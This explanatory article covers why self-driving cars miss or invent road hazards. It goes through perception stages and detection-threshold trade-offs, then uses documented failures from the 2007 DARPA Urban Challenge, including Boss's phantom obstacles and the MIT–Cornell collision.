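# Why self-driving cars fail to recognise unusual road hazards

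## How does a self-driving car see the road, and what counts as an unusual hazard?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. Sensors measure the surroundings many times a second. Perception software turns those measurements into a description of what is around the car, which the rest of the software uses to choose a path and a speed. Perception works well for things that are common in traffic, such as cars, cyclists, lane markings and traffic lights. It works less well for things a car rarely encounters, such as a ladder in the lane, a cloud of dust, or a street that a work crew closed an hour ago. Each of these is rare, but there are many of them, and engineers call them collectively the long tail. Waymo (2026), a company that runs driverless taxis, wrote in a post about its newest sensors that its cars regularly encounter "one-in-a-million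 events" because they drive millions of miles a week.

A car can fail on such an event by driving into a chain that its software never detected. It can also detect every cone around a closed lane and still drive in between them. Better sensors might prevent the collision with the chain, but they would not keep the car out of the closed lane.

### Who is driving

"Self-driving" covers two arrangements, which differ in who is there to catch a mistake. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car controls both steering and speed while a person supervises. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of lane centering combined with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. This is driver assistance, and the person at the wheel is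 still the driver, "even if your feet are off the pedals", as PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign, puts it. At Level 4, nobody in the car needs to drive or watch, provided the car stays within its operating domain, the roads and conditions its developer designed it for. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, sums up the two arrangements as "You Drive, You Monitor" and "System Drives, You Ride". At Level 3, between the two, the system drives in limited conditions and a person must take over on request.

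Level 4 is no longer experimental. Waymo's driverless service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

If a driver-assistance system overlooks an obstacle, an attentive person may still brake, although the Congressional Research Service lists poor vigilance and overreliance among the problems that studies have found. A driverless car has no such backup on board. Its operator may employ remote assistance staff to answer the car's requests for help, but an obstacle the car overlooks triggers no request. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) write in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that a miss leaves no trace at run time.

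### One obstacle, from laser pulse to brake

Most self-driving systems use some mix of cameras, lidar, radar and a prior map. Cameras record colour and texture, which lets the system read traffic lights and signs. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and produces a cloud of 3D points by day or night. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects, and keeps working in rain and snow. The prior map is a detailed 3D model that the company builds before any car drives in an area. It includes kerbs, lane markers, crossings, traffic lights and stop signs. The cars Waymo (2017) described found their position by comparing this map with live sensor readings. Companies disagree about how much of this equipment a car needs. Fortune (2025) contrasted Waymo, which keeps lidar and radar as a backup, with Tesla, which was relying on cameras alone.

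Suppose a wooden pallet has fallen off a lorry and lies in the car's lane, 80 metres ahead. That is well within the range of up to 300 metres that Waymo (2020) gave for its sensors. The camera records a patch of brown pixels, and a few lidar pulses bounce back from the wood.

Those few points arrive among thousands from the road itself, and the software has to separate the two. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) describes one method. The program starts at the lowest laser beam, nearest the car, and computes the slope from each point to the next. It counts the points as road while the slope stays under about 5 degrees, and treats a sharp rise as the start of something standing on the road. It also discards anything high enough to drive under, such as a bridge.

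The next step is detection, in which a trained network draws a box around each group of points or pixels that resembles an object and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. Classification then labels the box, usually from a fixed list that includes labels such as "car" and "pedestrian". Tracking links the box to boxes in earlier frames, which gives the object a history and a velocity. The survey *To New Beginnings* (2025) identifies this linking as the central difficulty of tracking, because in a busy scene it may be unclear which detection belongs to which existing track. The pallet is easy to link between frames because it isn't moving.

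The prediction software forecasts where each tracked object will be over the next several seconds, and in this case it forecasts that the pallet will stay where it is. The planning software picks a trajectory that avoids all the forecast positions, here by braking or changing lane, and the control software turns that trajectory into steering and brake commands.

Each stage works mostly from the output of the one before it. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, points out that a small early error can therefore grow into a wrong path later. Kapse also notes that a detector typically passes on only a box and a label, so the planner never receives the surrounding context that would help with a decision. Many newer systems replace the chain with a single network that maps sensor data straight to a path. The stages are harder to pick out in such a network, but they are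 still useful for describing what went wrong.

### What makes a hazard unusual

Researchers have defined unusual hazards in at least two ways, and the definitions do not pick out the same events.

In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define corner cases by the model's training data. A sensor sample *x* with correct label *y* is a corner case if *P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0, where *P* is the distribution of samples and labels the model saw in training. An event therefore stops being a corner case once the training set includes enough examples of it. Schmidt and colleagues mention an earlier scheme that counted a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

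In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead define unusual hazards by how the car responds. They used an AI model to score more than 100,000 clips from the test cars of Motional, a driverless-car company, and kept a clip only if something odd had made the car brake, yield, wait or otherwise change what it was doing. Human experts then accepted about 82% of the clips the model passed to them. A strange animal standing well back on the verge is a corner case only under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, and a double-parked van only under Huang and colleagues'. The hazards that cause the most trouble meet both definitions because they are unfamiliar to the software and require a response.

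They fall into five kinds:

- An object of an unknown kind. An animal that appears nowhere in the training data stands in the road. The software has no correct label to give it.
- A known object in a strange pose or place. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) has the example of people on a billboard. A detector that labels them as people is right about the picture and wrong about the street.
- Matter that looks solid and is not, or the reverse. Spray behind a car on a wet road reflects laser pulses, and the lidar program of Buerkle and colleagues reported it as an obstacle. Floodwater has the opposite effect: it can look like a flat road and hide a deep dip.
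- A thin or small object, such as a chain across the entrance to a car park. Most laser pulses pass above or below it. When Buerkle and colleagues checked the labelled objects in a set of recordings from the company Lyft, more than 99.8% of the relevant ones had over two lidar points on them. Nobody can assume the same of a chain.
- A road whose meaning has changed. A police officer signals a car to stop while the traffic light is green, an example from *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026).

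Bad weather is missing from the list because it makes all five harder and can cause trouble with perfectly ordinary objects too.

Unlike the other four kinds of hazard, a changed road may contain only familiar objects, such as cones, barrels and workers in bright jackets. Their arrangement is new, and it overrides the painted lines and the prior map. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which uses road works as a test bed, lists closures that contradict the map, traffic sent down the opposite side of the road, and flaggers holding stop and slow paddles. It also cites 898 deaths in US work zones in 2023, a count that covers human drivers. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) suggests why such places are hard. It ranks corner cases by how difficult they are to detect, from faulty pixels (the easiest) through single strange objects to situations that only make sense over a sequence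 of images (the hardest).

### Where the failure happens

The pallet could defeat the software at any of several points, and a collision looks much the same from outside whichever it was.

A car's sensors may never register a hazard such as a pallet on the road. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes missing a single object from having a blind region, an area that no sensor covers because of where the sensors sit on the car. Delay can have a similar effect. If an overloaded processor reports the pallet a second late, the car keeps driving towards it in the meantime.

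A car can also miss a hazard that its sensors detected, because the software discards the readings. A pallet is low, for example, so a program that removes readings of the road surface may remove the pallet as well. Buerkle and colleagues note that earlier work, including their own, assumed that road points and noise could easily be excluded without making the car less safe, but that in practice this is not straightforward.

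Misclassification causes harm at later stages, because the software uses an object's label to predict how it will move. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives the example of software that mistakes a pedestrian for a stationary object. The software then predicts that the person will stay put, and the planner may choose a manoeuvre that is safe around a post but dangerous around someone about to step forward.

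Tracking can fail even when detection works most of the time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops an object after nine missed detections in a row, and by the paper's calculation, five more misses lead to a crash. Fourteen consecutive misses could therefore cause a collision even if the detector had found the stopped vehicle in every earlier frame. The tracker can also keep following an object but have its position or speed wrong, which makes the forecast of where it will be wrong too.

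The last possibility is that the car detects everything correctly and still does the wrong thing. For example, the software may find each cone in a row across a lane, label it, and track it as a small stationary object. The planner then finds a gap between two cones that is wide enough for the car. Every measurement was correct, but nothing in the system represented the row as a closure. *Drive-P2D* (2026), a driving test for AI models that handle images and text together, has a category for errors like this, in which perception may be correct but the reasoning that follows breaks traffic rules or causality.

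### Why fewer misses mean more phantoms

A detector produces far more candidate boxes than there are objects, and most of the boxes have low scores. Engineers therefore set a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Raising the threshold reduces reports of phantom obstacles, where nothing is in the way, but makes the software miss more real ones.

Buerkle and colleagues measured the effect on PointPillars, a well-known lidar detector, using the Lyft recordings. They counted only objects on the road within 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side, 3,046 in all. They considered an object detected if the detector's box overlapped the true one at all.

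| Confidence threshold | Misses | Phantom obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 115 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 |

No row is good in both columns. The totals also don't show how abruptly the result can change for a single object. In one scene, raising the threshold by 0.1 made the detector lose a truck directly ahead. At a threshold of 0.3, most of the missed objects were partly hidden behind something else, but one was a cyclist in plain view.

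Where to set the threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a phantom. Taylor and colleagues write this as a rule. Let λ be the number of phantoms one would accept to avoid one miss, and let *p* be the probability that a given detection is real. Keeping the detection costs 1 − *p* phantoms on average. Dropping it costs λ*p*, since with probability *p* it was a real object. Keeping it is the better choice when 1 − *p* ≤ λ*p*, which rearranges to

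*p* ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

If a miss is as bad as a false detection, λ is 1 and the software should keep only detections that are at least 50% likely to be real. If a miss is 99 times as bad, λ is 99 and the threshold falls to 1%.

A very low threshold would catch more objects, but it would also produce many false alarms. Taylor and colleagues took a general-purpose camera detector and set its threshold on clear daytime images so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, the same threshold missed 28 to 36%. Lowering it enough to get back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. These figures do not translate into needless stops, because a purpose-built system would do better and a tracker would discard many false alarms that appear only briefly. They do show how many false alarms a low threshold can produce in poor conditions. Even with the threshold almost at zero, the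 detector never produced a matching box for between 11 and 18% of objects.

Phantoms are dangerous because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that makers therefore tune automatic emergency braking to produce extremely few phantoms, and accept more misses as a result. The same paper proposes braking earlier and more gently, so that a phantom does less harm and makers can use a lower threshold. In the rule above, a milder response raises λ.

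It also helps to ignore objects that cannot matter. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) tested a detector that could find nearly every object only by producing so many false positives that it was of little practical use. In some settings, the results were much better when the evaluation covered only objects critical to the car's safety.

A single detector has to trade missed objects against phantom ones, but adding a second source of evidence can reduce this trade-off. When Buerkle and colleagues combined their slope-based lidar program with two trained networks, the combined system missed 4 objects and produced 59 phantoms. On the same recordings, PointPillars at its most sensitive missed 18 objects and produced 224 phantoms. The four objects the combined system missed were all vehicles largely hidden behind a nearer vehicle that the program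 had found.

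## How did the DARPA Urban Challenge cars decide what was an obstacle?

Self-driving cars in the 2000s already missed obstacles and detected ones that weren't there. They relied largely on rule-based perception, in which people wrote the tests for what counted as an obstacle or a vehicle. Several teams published detailed accounts of how such cars failed in the races that DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, organised between 2004 and 2007.

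### From the desert to a mock city

Congress wanted a third of US military ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and DARPA offered prize money to speed up the research. In March 2004 it set a 142-mile course through the desert. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) reports that the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. Neither course had any moving obstacles.

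In *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008) describe how their truck braked hard before a fork in the 2005 race and raised a dust cloud that its software registered as an obstacle. At the same time, the camera software favoured the wide road straight ahead, while the navigation software indicated a sharp left onto a narrow one. The system selected the correct turn too late, the truck strayed off the course, and DARPA disqualified it.

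The third race, the Urban Challenge, took place on 3 November 2007 at a disused air base in Victorville, California. The closed course was mostly streets in the base's old housing area, plus a few dirt roads. Leonard, How and colleagues explain in *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle* that each car had to cover about 60 miles within six hours while obeying traffic rules. Two days before the race, DARPA gave the finalists a map file with the positions of the roads, the number of lanes, the intersections and the parking spaces. Five minutes before the start, each team also received the list of checkpoints its car had to visit. Thirty professional drivers in Ford saloons provided traffic, and a chase car with an emergency-stop control followed each robot.

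Of the 89 teams that applied, 11 got through the qualifying rounds to the final. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) reports that six cars finished, three of them without human intervention. The winner was Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe that Carnegie Mellon University developed with General Motors and other companies. It took 4 hours and 10 minutes, about 19 minutes less than Stanford's Junior. The MIT and Cornell cars bumped into each other at low speed, but both finished.

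### Boss's rules for vehicles and obstacles

Boss carried 17 sensors, mostly lidar and radar. Its team made little use of cameras because it considered direct measurements of distance and speed more valuable than images, which are richer but harder to interpret. The perception software used the measurements to produce a grid map of static obstacles, a list of moving ones, and Boss's position on the road map.

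To make the grid, a program separated the lidar points that came from the ground from the rest, then marked the cells where the remaining points had accumulated. A wall, a traffic cone and a parked car all received the same mark, which meant only that something stood there. This crude method has one advantage with unusual hazards. The program could mark a ladder in the road without identifying it, as long as the ladder stood high enough for the program to tell it apart from the road.

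The software built its list of moving objects by searching the sensor data for shapes that might belong to vehicles. It discarded any that were too far from a road or matched nothing in a second, unfiltered map of the car's surroundings. Each remaining object became a track with two flags. The first, "moving", was on whenever the object's current speed was clearly above zero. The second, "observed moving", turned on once the object had been moving for about 0.4 seconds and turned off only after it had stood still for around 10 seconds.

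Because of the second flag, the software still treated a car as traffic for several seconds after it pulled up at a stop line. A car parked before Boss arrived never got the flag, so the software added it to the grid along with the walls and cones.

Boss used these flags and the map to identify vehicles. Any object that had moved recently and was in a lane or a parking lot counted as a vehicle, and nothing else did. Urmson and colleagues call this a "very primitive notion" and give an example of how it failed. When an object stood still in the lane ahead, Boss had to wait to find out whether it was traffic, so it waited as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. A human driver would know that the barrel wasn't going to move and would go round it at once.

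The software had a separate rule for blocked roads. It checked whether the marked cells stretched all the way across the road, and ignored any apparent blockage it had seen for less than about five seconds. If the blockage persisted, the route planner added a large penalty for driving through that stretch and gave a U-turn a small one. The software cancelled the blockage once the map showed a wide enough gap. A row of cones with a car-sized gap, like the one described earlier, would therefore not have counted as a closure.

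Road blocks can also disappear while the car is elsewhere, so the planner let the cost fade. The added cost *c* was

*c* = *p* · 2^(−*a*/*h*),

where *p* is the starting penalty, *a* is the time since Boss last saw the blockage, and *h* is a half-life. After one half-life the penalty is half as large, after two it is a quarter, and eventually it becomes so small that the planner treats the road as open again and may send the car back to look.

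The team chose this curve because perception was unreliable. The software sometimes recorded one blockage as several, and each record added *p* to the starting penalty. If the penalty had fallen by a fixed amount each minute, four records would have kept Boss away roughly four times as long as one. Because the penalty halved at regular intervals, four records added only two half-lives, the time it took to fall from 4*p* to *p*. Boss could still waste time returning repeatedly to a barrier that nobody was ever going to remove.

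### Boss's phantom obstacles

Urmson and colleagues describe six incidents in detail, three from the qualifying rounds and three from the final. In all six, the software treated Boss's path as more obstructed than it was.

The dust cloud appeared in qualifying, on a course that tested intersections and blocked roads. Boss met a road block and began a U-turn, and two of its wheels climbed a kerb. It stirred up dust as it backed down. The lidar pulses bounced off the dust, so the software marked the cells in front of the car as occupied. A tree branch hung behind the car, and the software registered too little room to reverse. With obstacles detected in front and behind, Boss stayed in place, turning its wheels back and forth for about a minute.

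Normally, the software would have cleared the cells once the dust settled and the lidar could detect that they were empty. But this cloud had risen very close to the car, at the edge of its blind spot, where a special rule stopped the software from ever clearing an obstacle. The rule makes sense for a solid object such as a post, which is still there when it slips out of view, but it kept the dust marked as an obstacle after the dust had gone. Boss got free because its small movements eventually brought the cell back into view, and the software could confirm that it was empty. The team then removed the rule.

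In the final, Boss detected false obstacles while leaving a dirt road over a bumpy transition to a paved one. Its main lidar was slightly out of calibration, and the error combined with the slope of the ground to make some points on the surface register as an obstacle. Boss stopped for a long time and then crept forward. Every movement shifted the false obstacle, so the planner had to find a new path each time. The false obstacles vanished once the car was on the paved road.

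Later, an oncoming robot partly hid the chase car behind it, and Boss's tracker briefly estimated the chase car's orientation wrongly, as if it were turning into Boss's lane. Boss braked and swerved towards a concrete barrier, and DARPA happened to pause the whole race mid-manoeuvre. When the race resumed, the software calculated that the barrier was too close for any safe movement. Boss turned its wheels for about a minute, by which time its estimate of its own position had drifted sideways by about 2 centimetres, enough for the planner to find a path.

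The remaining incident in the final started with a real vehicle. Boss queued behind a car at a stop line and stayed there after the car drove off. Its planner ran a quick check for obstacles before each attempt to compute a path, but a bug kept that check from using up-to-date positions, so the car's old position blocked every attempt. Boss finally turned round and took a 2.7-kilometre detour.

The other two qualifying incidents had little to do with the sensors. In one, the team had drawn some lanes wrongly on the map, so the software predicted that other cars would drive into Boss's path. In the other, overcautious planner settings ruled out every way past two parked cars. The software misread what was physically there in three of the six incidents, those with the dust, the sloping ground and the half-hidden chase car.

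### The Ford-led truck

Another finalist was the XAV-250, a converted Ford F-250 pickup from Intelligent Vehicle Systems (IVS), a team led by Ford and the suppliers Delphi and Honeywell. McBride and colleagues, who built the truck, give examples of phantoms and of a near-collision with a real object.

The first phantom obstacles appeared during a demonstration for DARPA, months before the race. The team had marked lanes with reflective tape, and the lidar software reported obstacles along the lines. A lidar beam spreads into a spot, and the sensor normally computes distance from when the returning light is brightest, which corresponds to the middle of the spot. Reflective tape returns so much light that the detector saturates as soon as the edge of the spot touches it. The measured distance is therefore too short as the beam sweeps onto the tape and too long as it leaves. This jump in distance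 could exceed half a metre far from the car, and the software registered it as an object.

The program counted something as an obstacle if it rose more than 0.25 metres above the ground and neighbouring cells supported the reading. For the demonstration, the team raised the limit to 1 metre to remove phantom obstacles. The tape lines disappeared from the map, but the program would also have ignored a wooden pallet or a low crate. Newer, trained detectors have the same threshold problem.

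The team soon replaced most of its software with code from MIT, but in qualifying the truck had new trouble with kerbs. Kerbs are harder to detect than most obstacles because they are often less than 10 centimetres high. The software looked for small changes of height between neighbouring cells of its map, which also occur at speed bumps, drain covers and gutters. At a stop sign where a side street met a larger road, the software detected a possible kerb across the truck's path. The cause was either the gutter between the two roads or the crown of the road ahead, the slight hump that lets rain run off. The truck waited until its brake controller overheated and stopped applying the brakes, then rolled across the street onto a lawn.

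MIT's own car ran the same software and seemed less prone to the error. McBride and colleagues suspected that their lidars were too precise for the software. Two of them took a reading every 0.02 degrees, while MIT's equivalents took one every degree. A program that looks for height differences between neighbouring points will find more of them, including meaningless ones, when the measurements are finer. The team replayed all its recordings and adjusted the settings until the false kerbs were gone.

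In the final, the truck came to another junction of this kind and again detected a kerb that was not there. Tuning on old recordings had removed the false kerbs in those recordings, but not this one. The software was designed to relax the rule against crossing kerbs after about 90 seconds of waiting. But during qualifying the truck had left the road to get round a barricade, so the engineers had made the wait about ten times longer while they worked on a fix, and they forgot to change it back. DARPA removed the truck for excessive delay. When the team went to collect it, the planner already had a valid path and was waiting for the timer to run out.

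The near-collision happened in qualifying, on a course with parked cars and other obstructions. The team had switched off the front radars because they kept registering ground reflections as obstacles, so the truck relied on lidar to detect what was ahead. Midway through the course the truck drove over a kerb, the jolt knocked a memory chip out of its socket, and the program that processed the main lidar's data crashed. The map then showed no obstacles from that sensor. The truck rolled at idling speed towards a plastic banner, and DARPA stopped it by radio just before it hit.

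McBride and colleagues think that the front radar would probably have detected the banner. Afterwards they switched it back on, tilted it upwards to avoid detecting the ground, and discarded readings from beyond about 20 metres so that overhanging branches and bridges would not set it off. Switching the radar off had seemed an easy improvement because it had reported obstacles that did not exist, while the lidar had been reliable. The drawback became apparent only when the lidar program failed. The software also did not distinguish an empty road from a map that had stopped receiving data.

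### How Boss got unstuck

Boss also had bugs and detected phantom obstacles. It still won, largely because recovery routines took over whenever the planner reported failure or the car made less than 10 metres of progress in 90 seconds.

The routine for ordinary lanes, called shimmy, gave the planner a new target about 20 metres down the lane. If the planner could not reach it, shimmy tried targets further on, out to about 40 metres. If they all failed, it chose a point 10 metres behind the car, so that Boss would back up and its sensors could scan the scene from a different place. It then tried the forward targets again, slightly shifted. If Boss was still stuck, shimmy marked the road as blocked and switched to a U-turn. On a one-way street, where a U-turn was impossible, it dropped the requirement to stay near the lane.

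At intersections, the jimmy routine first let the planner use the whole junction and then tried different exits. In parking lots, shake tried a triangular pattern of positions around a target. When these options ran out, bake chose targets further and further along the road network. A separate routine, wiggle, was the last resort. If Boss had not moved at least 1 metre in five minutes, wiggle sent it to a random spot nearby and then let it start afresh.

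The software counted the failures and allowed riskier manoeuvres as the count rose. A success reset the count to zero, but if the same trouble returned immediately, the software resumed from the earlier level and skipped the steps that had not helped.

The routines chose their targets without using the obstacle map, although the planner still had to find a collision-free path to each one. A false obstacle in the map could therefore block a particular path, but it could not stop the software from choosing another target. This suited the errors that Boss made, because false obstacles often depend on when and from where the car senses them. Dust settles, and a patch of sloping ground looks different from a metre further on, while a concrete barrier is still there after the car has backed up and tried again. By moving and sensing again, Boss was in effect testing whether an obstacle was real,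 although its software did not describe the manoeuvre as a test.

Urmson and colleagues counted 17 times that Boss's recovery system stepped in during the final. It resolved 14 of these at the first level, usually in ways an onlooker would not have noticed. All 17 took a total of 11 minutes, more than half of it spent on the three difficult ones. The team called this robustness "a key element of winning the Urban Challenge", and the comparison with the IVS truck supports that claim. Both vehicles detected obstacles that did not exist, but Boss tried something else within a minute or two in most cases, while the truck waited for a timer to run out. The Boss team thought that asking a person for help would have been even quicker.

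Recovery of this kind starts only when the vehicle stops making progress, so it can correct for a false obstacle but not for a real one that the car failed to detect. The IVS truck was making steady progress as it rolled towards the banner, so a routine like shimmy would not have started. Getting a stuck vehicle moving again can also be dangerous. *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, an eyewitness report by Oren, describes how TerraMax, a 12-ton truck, seemed to freeze for twenty minutes while trying to park. It then suddenly accelerated, jumped a kerb and headed for a building before someone shut it down.

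### The call for a richer representation

After the race, Urmson and colleagues concluded that "human-level urban driving will require a rich representation". Boss's representation consisted of lanes and the connections between them, a grid of obstacles and kerbs, a second grid of areas hidden from view, and a list of rectangles with predicted motions. This was enough to keep the car from hitting things at up to 30 miles an hour, but it did not record what most of those things were. The team expected more information of this kind to let future cars behave more intelligently.

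The barrel is the team's own example, and several of the other incidents fit the same diagnosis. Software that could recognise dust would not have needed to keep it in memory as if it were a post. Nor would it have had to use a few centimetres of height to tell a gutter from a kerb if it could recognise gutters. But better recognition would not have corrected the lidar's calibration or the ordinary programming error that left a stale position for the departed car.

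A car could also identify an object correctly without knowing what it was doing there. At one four-way stop, Oren watched a robot freeze with its chase car parked close behind. Cornell's car came up behind them, paused, pulled out to pass, and then froze too, blocking one road into the junction. Oren guessed that the Cornell car's software had classed the two stopped vehicles as just obstacles. The right response depended on whether they were waiting their turn or had broken down, and labelling them correctly as cars would not have been enough to determine that.

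Urmson and colleagues, whose team won the challenge, saw little promise in writing rules for all such cases by hand. They suggested machine learning for many of the remaining problems, because the models those problems required were "difficult to explicitly encode".

### What the race left out

The Urban Challenge was harder than the desert races but much easier than driving in a city. It had no pedestrians, so a car could win without being able to tell a person from a post. It also had no traffic lights or bumper-to-bumper traffic, and the weather hardly varied.

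Little on the course was completely new to the teams, either. By May 2007, six months before the final, they could read which behaviours DARPA would judge. Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) reproduces part of the list, which includes staying in lane, stopping at stop lines, queueing and making U-turns. DARPA also supplied aerial photographs and let teams preview the final course. The IVS engineers used this knowledge to add extra waypoints to the map wherever they expected trouble. Parking spaces were guaranteed to be empty, and Boss's software relied on that guarantee. If a space looked occupied, the shake routine kept trying new angles, on the assumption that the obstacle was an error or would soon move.

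Road blocks tested how the cars responded to a change in the road, but DARPA built them as physical barriers, which suited software that treated a closure as a wall. The cars did not have to interpret a police officer's signal or work out which lane a line of cones was meant to close. The dust, the sloping ground and the gutter were ordinary features of the site, not staged tests, and they stopped cars that had passed the qualifying rounds or were still in them.

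The conditions also made mistakes less serious. Speeds were low, and concrete barriers lined parts of the course. A car could sit motionless for a minute with its wheels turning and still win. DARPA could halt any car by radio, so someone watching from outside could stop a truck that was about to hit a banner.

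## Why did the MIT and Cornell cars collide in 2007?

About four and a half hours into the Urban Challenge final, MIT's car Talos overtook Cornell's car Skynet at a junction and turned across its front. They touched at roughly walking pace, and both finished the race with minor scrapes. The accident is unusually well documented because both cars had logged their sensor data and their software's decisions, and the two teams analysed the logs together. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) traces the accident to assumptions that had worked in many similar situations but failed in this one.

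The weather was fine and visibility was good. Skynet reached the junction first, followed by its chase car and then Talos. Skynet pulled out, stopped, backed up towards the stop line, moved forward and stopped again. Meanwhile, Talos squeezed past the chase car on the left, paused at the stop line, and set off to pass Skynet, also on the left. Talos drew alongside and began turning right into the lane ahead, and Skynet started to move.

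### How a phantom obstacle stopped Skynet

Skynet's software had to work out which object each lidar or radar measurement came from. Let *Z* be all the measurements so far, *N* an assignment of those measurements to objects, and *X* the objects' positions and speeds. The software split the problem in two:

*p*(*N*, *X* | *Z*) = *p*(*N* | *Z*) · *p*(*X* | *N*, *Z*).

The first factor is the probability that an assignment is right, given the measurements. The second describes where the objects are if that assignment is right. The software sampled possible assignments at random and ran standard tracking filters on each sample. If the software settled on a wrong assignment, the filters could work perfectly and still report an object that did not exist.

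The junction made errors of this kind more likely and more disruptive. Cornell's software drew each lane as a polygon by joining DARPA's GPS waypoints with straight lines, which works badly on sharp bends. On this bend, concrete barriers took up much of the polygon, and the software would not plan a path outside it. Cornell's car, Skynet, therefore had to drive close to the barriers, where its laser scanners and radars produced more false detections. With so little room, a slight change in a barrier's measured shape could rule out every path. Skynet would then tap its brakes until the measurements changed back, usually within one or two planning cycles of a tenth of a second each.

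This time a wrong assignment created a phantom obstacle partway into the lane, and Skynet braked hard. The software deleted the phantom after about 2 seconds, but the phantom's restrictions on Skynet's path lasted long enough for the planner to mark the lane as blocked. This triggered a recovery routine that, like Boss's, relaxed more rules each time an attempt failed. The routine ran ten times during the race.

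First, Skynet backed up to get a better angle. It still had not completed the turn, so the routine stayed active and began to ignore small obstacles. Skynet moved forward until errors in the lidar readings ruled out its path again, and the software began to ignore the lane boundaries as well. The barriers still seemed to block the way. The team had added a rule against reversing twice to prevent an endless loop, so the car waited on a timer. Just as Talos pulled out to pass, a small variation in the lidar data made the path appear clear, and Skynet drove forward.

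The software in Cornell's car, Skynet, ignored MIT's car, Talos, which was beside it. Skynet's traffic-monitoring program ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane polygon. The recovery routine had already stopped confining Skynet's path to that polygon, but the software still used it to select which vehicles to take into account. The path-planning program also ignored Talos, because Talos was not yet in front of Skynet.

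The sensors were also weak on that side. Skynet's sideways-facing lidars scanned in a vertical plane, so they measured position poorly and could not measure speed. The software began tracking Talos as a moving object only 1 second before the impact, when Talos came into view of the forward scanners. About half a second later Talos was too close for them to measure, so the software treated its speed and heading as constant. With barriers on the right and Talos on the left, Skynet had nowhere to swerve. According to its logs, it did not change speed or direction before the impact.

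### Why Talos treated Skynet as a fixed object

Talos's lidar detected Skynet, but Talos's software classified it as static because it was travelling at about 1.5 metres per second, and only objects faster than 3.0 metres per second counted as moving. The software marked a no-go area ahead of each moving object, which grew with the object's speed. It made no forecast for static objects, so Talos could plan a path close in front of Skynet.

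The threshold was high because the software measured low speeds badly. It grouped neighbouring lidar points into clusters, matched them to the clusters from the previous scan, and compared their outlines. At 15 scans a second, an outline that shifted by 20 centimetres between scans would appear to move at 3 metres per second. Skynet was moving 10 centimetres per scan. The outline of a parked car or a barrier can also shift because more of it comes into view as the lidar moves. The software averaged its estimates over time, but Leonard and colleagues found that noise could still easily swamp a low speed.

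A further source of error is known as the aperture problem. Suppose Talos drives past a narrow gap between two obstacles, with a long wall behind them. The lidar detects only the patch of wall that is visible through the gap. As Talos moves forward, its line of sight through the gap sweeps backwards along the wall, so the patch seems to be an object travelling the other way. If Talos moves at speed *v*, parallel to the wall, with the gap at distance *a* to its side and the wall at distance *b*, the patch moves at

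*v*(*b* − *a*)/*a*.

If the car is travelling at 5 metres per second, with the gap 5 metres away and the wall 10 metres away, the patch of wall visible through the gap appears to approach at 5 metres per second, like an oncoming car. Software can try to work out which parts of the background a nearer object is hiding. With a 64-laser lidar like the one on Talos, the software must also account for each obstacle's height, which makes the calculation much harder.

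MIT's accounts differ on how much this mattered. Leonard and colleagues write that such phantoms had little effect on the planner because they tended to move parallel to Talos. But Fletcher and colleagues attribute the high threshold to the aperture problem and the changing viewpoint.

Talos's software was once designed to recognise vehicles. An early version classed anything about the size of a car as a car, which produced many false vehicles in cluttered streets. Until June 2007, the team identified cars by their size and closeness to a lane. Then, on one test run, sensor noise made the software lose track of a car waiting at a junction. When the car reappeared a moment later, the software gave it a new identity number and treated it as a new arrival, so Talos went out of turn. The loss of an object's tracking history also played a part in the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

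The MIT team concluded that some classification errors would always remain and that other parts of the software relied too heavily on the labels, so it replaced "vehicle" and "non-vehicle" with "moving" and "static". Under that scheme, a car that stops becomes a static object, like a wall. Boss's software avoided this by keeping a record for about 10 seconds that a stopped object had been moving. This helps only if the software detects the movement in the first place, and Skynet was travelling at half the speed Talos required to label an object as moving.

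As a second safeguard, Talos normally kept a buffer zone around an obstacle in its lane, so that it would queue behind a stopped car. Another rule left out this zone for obstacles inside a junction, on the assumption that they were signposts, traffic islands or overhanging trees. Skynet had stopped inside the junction, so Talos kept no buffer zone around it.

### The last half-second

Talos was passing with Skynet on its right and the edge of the permitted lane on its left. It then turned right to line up with the lane ahead. If Skynet had stayed where it was, Talos would have got past.

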